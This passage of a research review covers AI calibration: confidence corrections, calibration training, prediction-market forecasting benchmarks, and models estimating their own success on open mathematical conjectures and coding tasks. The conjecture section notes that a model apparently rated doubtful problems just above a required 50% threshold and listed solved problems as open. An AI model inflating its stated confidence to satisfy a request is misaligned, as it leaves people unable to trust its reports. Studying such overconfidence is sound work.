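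On all four medical image sets, the two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers. This differs from the pattern that the 2021 results suggested.

The amount of pretraining can't be the whole explanation either. The Vision Transformer was also pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, yet it lost calibration on shifted data like the other older models. The newer models also differ in training methods, and Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

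The image studies give little support to the claim that scale itself protects calibration when the data changes. The most plausible explanation for the newer models' robustness is that their training data and methods made the changed images more familiar. If the same is true of language models, they should be worse calibrated on rare kinds of question, where Apple's theory is also weakest.

### Borrowed corrections for language models

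For language models, researchers have mostly tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of question works on another. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their corrections need no marked answers because they use agreement between answers in place of correctness. The researchers ask a model each question twice, record whether the two answers agree, and then learn how often answers at each confidence level are repeated.

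One version of the correction relabels the average token probability of the response, and the other first trains a small predictor on the model's internal state. Each was fitted on 400 questions and tested separately on a different group of languages within one mathematics set, a different mathematics set, and a different set of factual or science questions. The table shows average ECE.

| Change | No correction | Relabelled token probability: same set | Relabelled token probability: changed set | Trained predictor: same set | Trained predictor: changed set |
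|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 0.135 | not reported | 0.081 | not reported | 0.076 |
| Mathematics set | 0.101 | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| Question-answering set | 0.290 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

The corrections carried over well between languages, where the mathematics stayed similar. Between mathematics sets, the relabelled token probabilities were worse than no correction, and the trained predictor gave almost no improvement. Between question-answering sets, both corrections still helped, but much less than on familiar questions.

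Zollo and colleagues also measured sampled confidence, using 100 extra answers to each test question. Its ECE was 0.045 across languages, 0.035 on mathematics and 0.141 on question answering, lower than with either correction in all three cases. Sampled confidence does not depend on a correction fitted on old data, which could become outdated.

Afrin and Shihab ran a larger set of 448 transfers, with eight small language models acting as judges. Each judge read an answer written by another model and stated the probability that it was correct. The answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, exam questions, programming and summaries, with 40 answers in each. The researchers fitted corrections on 24 marked answers from one domain and tested them on 24 answers from another.

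Besides a single temperature, they tried Platt scaling, which adds a second parameter that shifts all the probabilities up or down. They also tried a base-rate correction like the one in the clinic example, which estimates the new base rate from unmarked answers. The last column shows how often a correction made the Brier score worse than leaving the confidence unchanged.

| Correction | Marked answers from | Average Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
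|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.414 | 0.393 | |
| One temperature | one other domain | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| One temperature | the seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | one other domain | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling plus base-rate correction | one other domain | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
| One temperature | the new domain, 16 answers | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

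Sixteen marked answers from the new domain were more useful than any correction borrowed from elsewhere. The result is still modest, because giving 50% to every answer would score 0.25. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%, so much of the improvement probably came from moving severely overconfident judges' probabilities closer to 50%.

This would also explain why the transferred temperature did less harm than Platt scaling. A temperature can move a probability toward 50% but never past it. Platt scaling can instead fit the old domain's accuracy, and in about a fifth of the fits it gave nearly the same probability for every answer. Like the 70% model above, such a forecast becomes miscalibrated as soon as accuracy changes.

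The base-rate correction improved Brier scores in a simulation where only the base rate changed, but worsened them on average across real domains. Importance weighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in a simulation designed to require it. It had no effect across real domains, because the questions in any two domains shared so little vocabulary that no old question resembled the new ones.

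Better judges gained less from corrections fitted on another domain. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, whereas fitting it on 16 answers from the new domain improved the score to about 0.18. The Claude result rests on one model and 56 transfers, but it makes sense that the wrong correction can more easily do harm when a model's confidence is more accurate to begin with.

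### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Calibration training changes the model itself, so it might teach a more general skill than a correction does. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, tested this with two models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, both trained on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

In their method, the model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward scores the first against the share of correct answers among the responses sampled for that problem, because the model hasn't yet made its own attempt. It scores the second against whether that answer was correct. Both scores use squared error, and a correct answer earns a separate reward.

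Finlay and colleagues then tested the models on new mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar datasets: GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which have factual questions. The table shows the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering. "Correctness only" and "Brier reward" are the training methods from the earlier Qwen3-8B experiments.

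| Test set | Model | Accuracy (CALIBER) | ECE before training | ECE, correctness only | ECE, Brier reward | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics | 30 billion | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 7 billion | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| GPQA | 30 billion | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
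| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Training for correctness alone raised ECE in all eight comparisons, even on mathematics, where it had lowered ECE for Qwen3-8B. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that, after this training, the 30-billion-parameter model stated about 99% confidence on all four sets, including SimpleQA, where it answered 5% of the questions correctly.

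Calibration training on mathematics clearly helped on the other subjects. With CALIBER, the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE was as low on GPQA as on mathematics. Its ECE on TriviaQA was five times as high as on mathematics, though its AUROC was better (0.857 against 0.797). The ranking of answers by confidence therefore transferred better than the level of confidence, as it did from trivia to arithmetic in Anthropic's 2022 study.

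CALIBER lowered confidence on SimpleQA, but not nearly enough. The 7-billion model's average confidence was about 78% on mathematics and 35% on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 5%. Its Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.163, whereas a forecast of 5% for every answer would have scored about 0.05. The model's confidence apparently reflected that these questions were harder for it. But it got about 78% of problems like its training problems right, so it probably had little training on a subject where it was almost always wrong.

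The larger model wasn't consistently better calibrated. With CALIBER, its ECE was lower than the smaller model's on mathematics and GPQA but higher on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The two models have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

One rival method turned the 30-billion-parameter model into a real example of a forecaster that gives everything the same confidence. This version stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics its ECE was excellent, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, about chance. Its published accuracy, ECE and Brier scores on all four sets fit a model that gives about 80% to every answer. That confidence was close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics, but 18 to 19 points too high on GPQA and TriviaQA, where accuracy was about 62%, and 76 points too high on SimpleQA.

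Models that do vary their confidence can also score similarly on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data. Finlay and colleagues trained a version of CALIBER with the two targets swapped, so that the reward scored the confidence before reasoning against the single answer and the confidence after answering against the group. The swapped 7-billion model had a slightly lower ECE than the normal one on mathematics, 0.024 against 0.028, but a much higher one on SimpleQA, 0.529 against 0.296. The swapped 30-billion model was clearly worse even on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.087 against 0.022.

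## Forecasting events after the training data end

The unfamiliar questions in those tests already had written answers, possibly in text the models trained on. Questions about the future remove that possibility, because a model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened. Calibration also has its original weather-forecasting meaning here, since the model gives a probability to an event in the world rather than to its own answer being right.

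Prediction markets supply thousands of such questions. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* treats these prices as the best available stand-in for the true probabilities. Researchers can therefore score a forecast against both the outcome and the market price at the time. The price shows how hard a question was, which a Brier score alone doesn't show.

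Waiting for events takes time, so many researchers use questions that have already been settled and pick models whose training data ended before the answers were known. This works only if they know when the training data ended.

### Six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions, drawn from more than 600,000 Polymarket markets between 2021 and 2026. The models saw only the question, with no search, news or market price, and returned a probability. Half of the questions were settled by the end of 2024. The other half were settled on or after 30 June 2025, and the researchers treat these as future events.

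Their baseline is a constant forecast equal to the share of later questions that resolved "yes". It scored 0.216, which implies that about 68% of the questions had the same answer. This baseline is slightly hard to beat, since a real forecaster wouldn't know that share in advance.

| Model | Training data end | Questions answered | Brier | Gain over constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
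| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | October 2023 | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | October 2023 | 1,502 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

All four Claude models beat the constant forecast, but only by 11% to 15%. The larger Qwen model roughly matched it, and the smaller one did worse.

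The researchers compared each pair of models by the difference between their scores on the questions both had answered. The larger Qwen's score was 0.024 lower than the smaller one's (95% interval 0.014 to 0.035), so size helped there. No newer or higher-tier Claude model did significantly better than its counterpart. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is within the margin of error, and Opus 4.6 was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 (interval 0.001 to 0.017).

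The interval for that last result only just excludes zero. If the four comparisons among Claude models were independent, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one interval would exclude zero by luck. The result is better evidence that the newer Opus didn't improve than that it got worse.

### Calibration and information

A Brier score depends on both calibration and how informative the forecasts are, so Li, Li and Cong also split it into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. They published the split only for "Opus", without giving the version. The total score is closest to that of Opus 4.6.

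| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the later questions, a reliability of 0.012 means that the stated probabilities typically differ from the observed frequencies by about 11 points. Eliminating that gap would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the remaining error comes from a lack of information, since resolution offsets just 16% of the uncertainty.

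The model's forecasts were less informative on the later questions but better calibrated, as you would expect if it hedged more when it knew less. The fourth step of the argument about capable agents requires this pattern. However, the intervals for the two reliability figures overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. Without the same split for the other models, the study can't show whether newer or larger models are better calibrated. It shows only that newer Claude models don't have better overall scores.

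The Claude models also tended to do badly on the same questions. On the later questions, the correlation between two Claude models' squared errors averaged 0.75, compared with 0.53 between a Claude model and a Qwen model. Two agents built on the same model family may therefore disagree less than feared in the argument about conflict, though partly because they make the same mistakes.

### Were the questions really in the future?

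Li, Li and Cong's table shows that only one of their four Claude models, Opus 4.1, has training data that end before 30 June 2025. This contradicts their statement that their boundary keeps the later questions outside the training data of all four. Of the later questions Sonnet 4.6 answered, 480 (about 42%) were settled after Sonnet 4.5's training data ended but before Sonnet 4.6's did. For Opus 4.6, the corresponding number is only 51.

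The newer models may therefore have seen some of the outcomes, yet they still didn't do better than the older ones. Any bias favoured the newer models, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing, but their scores may not reflect forecasting alone. Memorisation probably didn't help much. On questions settled by the end of 2024, which all four models' training data cover, the Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220, no better than on later questions.

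Sonnet 4.6 also gave no usable answer to 350 of the 1,502 later questions. The comparisons leave out these questions, and nobody knows whether they were harder than the rest.

The researchers conclude that the category of a question matters far more than the choice of model, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. On geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but there were only 34 questions. The interval for Opus 4.1 is about ±0.01 on all 1,502 questions and would be about ±0.07 on 34. Comparing each model's best and worst categories also picks out the ones where chance had the largest effect. In each of the three largest categories, the four Claude models' scores were within 0.013 of each other.

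A low score in a category doesn't necessarily reflect skill either. If nearly every weather question ended in "no", forecasting the same low probability every time would do very well on weather, and the study doesn't give the base rate for each category. It also has no market prices for comparison, so it can't show how much better a good forecaster would have done.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), does have market prices. It collects open questions from Kalshi every day, so no model can have seen the outcomes. The results cover 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025, about 76% of them in sports. Each event can have many contracts, such as one for every team that might win a championship. Every model received the current market prices and the same news reports, which a separate search system found.

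| Forecaster | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

All five selected models were better calibrated than the market, but only GPT-5 had a lower Brier score, and by less than the margin of error. Of the 23 models and settings Yang and colleagues tested, 18 had a lower ECE than the market and 5 had a higher one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had the highest ECE, at 0.165, compared with 0.061 for the company's ordinary V3 model.

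If a model matches the market's Brier score with better calibration, its forecasts must separate likely events from unlikely ones less well, because the score's uncertainty term is the same for both. The comparison isn't exact, since ECE uses absolute gaps and the Brier score weights every event equally. But results from simulated bets are consistent with it. Yang and colleagues had each model spend $1 per contract on the side it judged underpriced. Every model lost money on average. GPT-5 got back 94 cents per dollar, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, got back 98 cents.

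The models may have been better calibrated because they mostly stayed close to the market price but were more cautious. On contracts that ended in "yes", they usually gave a lower probability than the market did. If the market's high and low prices were too extreme, pulling them toward the middle would improve calibration without adding information, much as a temperature above 1 does.

Scores also depended on how the researchers asked for forecasts. In a side experiment on 100 events, they asked models ten times for a yes or no and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. GPT-5's Brier score rose from 0.165 with a stated probability to 0.239 with this method, and the other four models also got much worse. A model that assigns an event a 70% probability should answer "yes" every time, which makes its sampled confidence 100%. Stated confidence is therefore the better measure for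 forecasts of this kind.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion two months later. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 Kalshi questions from October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models got the question and its rules but no news or prices, and the prompt told them to be calibrated. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude beat a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that ended in "yes". Nel concludes that all the models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

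Much of this seems to come from a misunderstanding of the prompt. It asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that answers "no" and is 95% sure of it should write 5. If it writes 95 instead, and the event doesn't happen, its penalty is 0.90 rather than 0.0025. The published tables show that this probably happened often:

| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% | Published ECE | Accuracy | Average confidence |
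|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 65.7% | 81.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 67.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 65.3% | 80.1% |

The first two columns should nearly match, but only Claude's do. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave just one probability below 50%, so it was almost certainly stating confidence in its own answer. Nel, however, scored those figures as probabilities of "yes".

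The last two columns avoid most of this problem, because his average confidence counts 5% as 95% confidence in "no" and so is the same whichever way a model read the prompt. All five models were still overconfident, but much less so, by 4 points for Claude and 9 to 16 points for the others. The claim about extended reasoning loses its main support, since GPT-5.2's gap of 15 points is slightly smaller than Qwen3's.

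Claude's ECE of 0.120 is the most trustworthy of the five. Part of it is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.06 with so few questions. But Claude's probabilities were too extreme at both ends. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

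Apart from the prompt, the largest difference is that Prophet Arena's models could read the market price and KalshiBench's could not. When Yang and colleagues withheld parts of the information on 100 events, models with only prices did nearly as well as models with prices and news, and those with neither did worst. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) measured the value of the price more directly in *Do Your Own Research*. On the same Polymarket questions, hiding the price raised the Brier scores of commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075. With the price, the models in their test scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market's 0.189.

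The good calibration of models on Prophet Arena therefore comes partly from the market prices. A model that copied every price would have had an ECE of 0.069, lower than that of any model on KalshiBench.

The questions also differ, with sports making up 76% of Prophet Arena's events and 28% of KalshiBench's. Prophet Arena's ECE counts each of about 72,000 contracts equally, so events with many unlikely contenders carry extra weight.

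Afifi and colleagues show how much the choice of questions can matter. They kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, and let the models search but hid the price from them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 on these questions, compared with 0.227 on KalshiBench without search.

The difference can't be due to newer models, because KalshiBench tested the newer set and its results were worse. Kimi-K2 had an ECE of 0.048 on Prophet Arena and 0.298 on KalshiBench, but Nel describes his version as reasoning-enhanced, while Yang and colleagues list theirs without reasoning. The information and the misread prompt probably account for most of the gap.

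In both the Polymarket study and KalshiBench, a Claude model given only the question did slightly better than a constant forecast.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can also use real events to train calibration by applying the Brier reward to a forecast once the outcome is known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained 14-billion-parameter models this way on past questions, with news articles in the prompt. The combined forecasts from seven training runs had a Brier score of 0.190, better than much larger commercial models on the same questions.

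In an October 2026 paper, Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. They let the model run its own searches during training, and a filter removed results dated after each question's cutoff. They used GRPO with a Brier reward on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions and tested on 265 later ones.

Training lowered its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest in the comparison. It also made the model submit a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%, so the two ECE figures cover somewhat different sets of questions. The researchers emphasise that the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256, but that difference is far too small to matter on 265 questions.

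Both scores are also worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can't do worse than that on average, because its expected penalty on an event with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, at most 0.25. The other commercial models scored between 0.273 and 0.286, which suggests substantial miscalibration on questions where the market was undecided.

Other groups report larger gains from training on outcomes:

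- The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models, as it describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Higher is better on this scale, and a constant forecast would have scored 22.3.
- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that practised on questions generated from daily news. Its accuracy and calibration on forecasts both improved, and it also made fewer false claims on SimpleQA.

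The SimpleQA result is encouraging for the fourth step because the training contained only forecasts. It is less clear whether this training works better than a simple correction. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing the two using the same data and computing budget.

### The gap to expert forecasters

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but much worse ones than experts. In February 2026, Metaculus said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027.

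The gap seems to have closed faster than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the continuously updated forecasting test ForecastBench, announced that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

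Both results have limits. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with superforecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about the dates is fair. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, where forecasters receive the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it.

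The tournament winners are also specialised systems rather than ordinary chatbots. Start-ups build them by combining models from several companies and adding data suited to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind them.

None of these rankings measures calibration separately. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, concludes that AI systems are close to skilled humans but sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

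Models are also weak at conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts still expect them to trail superforecasters. The parties in Fearon's example need conditional forecasts, because each has to estimate its chance of winning if they fight.

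## Predicting one's own success: 100 open mathematical conjectures

Predicting whether one will succeed at a task is a simpler version of the forecast that Fearon's parties need. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and Rutgers, tested this ability in OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The study used mathematical conjectures that were supposed to be unsolved, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. The model is from the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave about 98% confidence to easy and hard document questions alike.

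### The list and the attempts

On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes and spaces. The researchers asked for 50 little-known problems and 50 better-known ones. The model had to be at least 50% confident of proving or disproving each in one or two focused sessions, and it estimated its probability of success on each. It then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search, numerical software and parallel copies of itself.

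One conjecture, for example, was that a certain weighted measure of a convex body's surface is always less than 2, in any number of dimensions. A cube with enough dimensions, such as nine, exceeds this limit. The model found this kind of counterexample while preparing the list, so the problem did not count.

The researchers excluded 13 problems in all:

- Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities. The model had solved two of them while preparing the list, and other mathematicians had published solutions to six. The model had listed five of those six as open.
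- Two had a missing condition in the study's wording, and the model's answers relied on the gap. In one, setting a parameter to zero made the equation true of everything.
- Three were not clear true-or-false questions.

The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures. Mathematicians solved three more after the forecasts, which count as failures for the model. The exclusions make little difference, since on the full list the model solved 13 of 100 and its average stated probability of success was 62%.

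The table groups the 87 problems by stated probability. The expected number is the number of problems multiplied by the average stated probability.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Expected solutions | Actual solutions | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 11.8 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12.3 | 3 | 17.6% |
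| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 6.6 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 53.7 | 9 | 10.3% |

Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof, has accepted the proofs of all nine solutions. Some of the harder proofs assume standard geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every solution is new. If some of the nine turned out not to count, the model would be even more overconfident.

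### Poor probabilities, useful ranking

The model's Brier score was 0.351. Predicting a 50% chance of success on every problem would have scored 0.25, and predicting 10.3%, the true success rate, would have scored 0.093. The model could not have done much better than 0.25, because it listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more, so each of the 78 failures among the 87 problems scored at least 0.25.

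Splitting the score by the bands in the table gives a reliability of about 0.267 and a resolution of about 0.010, so nearly all the avoidable error is miscalibration. Replacing each stated probability with its band's actual success rate would lower the score to about 0.083, only slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.093. Even this overstates the model's skill, because the correction uses the outcomes being predicted.

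The probabilities did help to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A random choice of 17 problems would include about two solved ones on average.

With only nine successes, the evidence for this ranking is weak. If the ratings carried no information, the 17 highest-rated problems would still include at least four of the nine solved ones about 7% of the time. The nine solutions came from about six separate arguments, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for links between problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). Eight of the nine solved problems were little known, and the model had rated the better-known one at 50%, the lowest value allowed.

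The overconfidence is much more certain. Even if the model always solved either all or none of the problems in a linked group, the number solved would have a standard deviation of about 7 around the expected 54. The model solved 45 fewer than expected.

### Choosing problems by one's own estimate

The model picked the problems using its own estimates, which favours problems it overrates. Suppose a system has a true 60% chance of solving each of 200 problems and a 20% chance of solving each of another 200. Its first estimate for each problem is 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half, so its first estimates are right on average.

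| First impression | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If the system reports its first impressions and lists only problems it rates at 50% or more, it lists the 100 in the top row. It expects to solve 80 of them and solves 60. Its errors balanced out over all 400 problems, but the list contains only cases where it overestimated its chances.

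A calibrated forecaster with the same impressions would account for how often they are wrong, and report 60% for the first group, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. It would list the same 100 problems, expect to solve 60, and solve 60. Calibration requires the right success rate at every stated probability, so leaving out the forecasts below 50% doesn't affect the calibration of the rest.

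Selection therefore can't excuse the model's result, though it may partly explain why the gap was so large. The model might be less overconfident on problems that someone else chose. The study also can't show how the model behaves when it gives a low probability.

The request may have raised the probabilities too. Nearly half of the 87 problems have ratings between 50% and 59%, just above the minimum. A model that has to produce 100 problems above a threshold can do so by rating doubtful ones at 50%, whereas a calibrated forecaster would have returned a shorter list.

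### What the forecasts assumed about effort

The probability of solving a problem depends on how much work goes into the attempt. The paper does not give the number of attempts or the amount of computation for each problem, and Khaitan and colleagues note that effort may have been unequal. If the model worked harder on problems it had rated highly, it would have solved more of them for that reason, making its ranking look better than it was. The original list also gave a time horizon of several weeks, but the paper describes one or two sessions, so it is unclear how much work each probability was based on.

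The study covers one model and one branch of mathematics, and no mathematicians made forecasts for comparison. The researchers chose the model because, in their experience, it was stronger at mathematics than Anthropic's Claude Fable.

In many of the failures, the model found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler statement but couldn't prove the simpler statement. It gave itself an 85% chance of success on a problem about a catenoid, a surface shaped like a soap film between two rings, and reduced the problem to two inequalities that it never proved.

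### Coding agents

Software tasks provide more evidence because hidden tests can quickly show whether a solution works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the idea behind Anthropic's trained "I know" output to whole tasks. They gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in real software projects. Separate copies of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at different stages.

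The table shows the average stated probability and AUROC for estimates made before any work, after reading the finished solution, and after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before: stated | Before: AUROC | After: stated | After: AUROC | Bug search: stated | Bug search: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
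| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

All nine Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Seeing the solution didn't help the three models tell good solutions from bad ones. Their AUROCs were slightly lower after reading the solution than before any work, though the differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution anchors the reviewer, much as a plausible reduction seems to have misled the model on the conjectures.

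Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by 11 points on working solutions and 12 on failing ones, so the estimates moved closer to the actual success rate but were no better at distinguishing working solutions from failing ones. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failing solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

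The copies also estimated their chances of success partway through the work. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop did not help predict failure, because confidence fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that Claude went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed.

### Do more capable models predict themselves better?

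*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models within three families on 1,140 short Python tasks. The models had to estimate their chance of success before attempting each task. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The GPT and Llama families showed neither trend. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

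In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models could see their earlier results.

All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly zero profit.

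The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from inaccurate probabilities. According to the argument about conflict, capable agents would not make this error. If both parties in Fearon's example put their chance of winning at 75%, no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

Barkan and colleagues also had ten models estimate their chance of success after every step of longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 instead lost confidence. The difference may arise because the Sonnet models judged their own work in progress, while separate copies of Opus judged its work. That would fit with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. But the models, tasks and prompts also differed,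 so the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

Agents that search for information can predict their own success better at the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested deep-research agents on three sets of difficult questions. The agents' stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and question set. The paper concludes that uncertainty early in a task can't predict failure. However, an agent needs the early estimate to decide whether to start a task that would use a lot of resources.

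### Predicting what another agent will do

An agent in a conflict also has to predict its rival. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's next move, then chose their own at the same time. The 30 possible moves were numbered from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (full nuclear war), but the models saw only descriptions of the moves.

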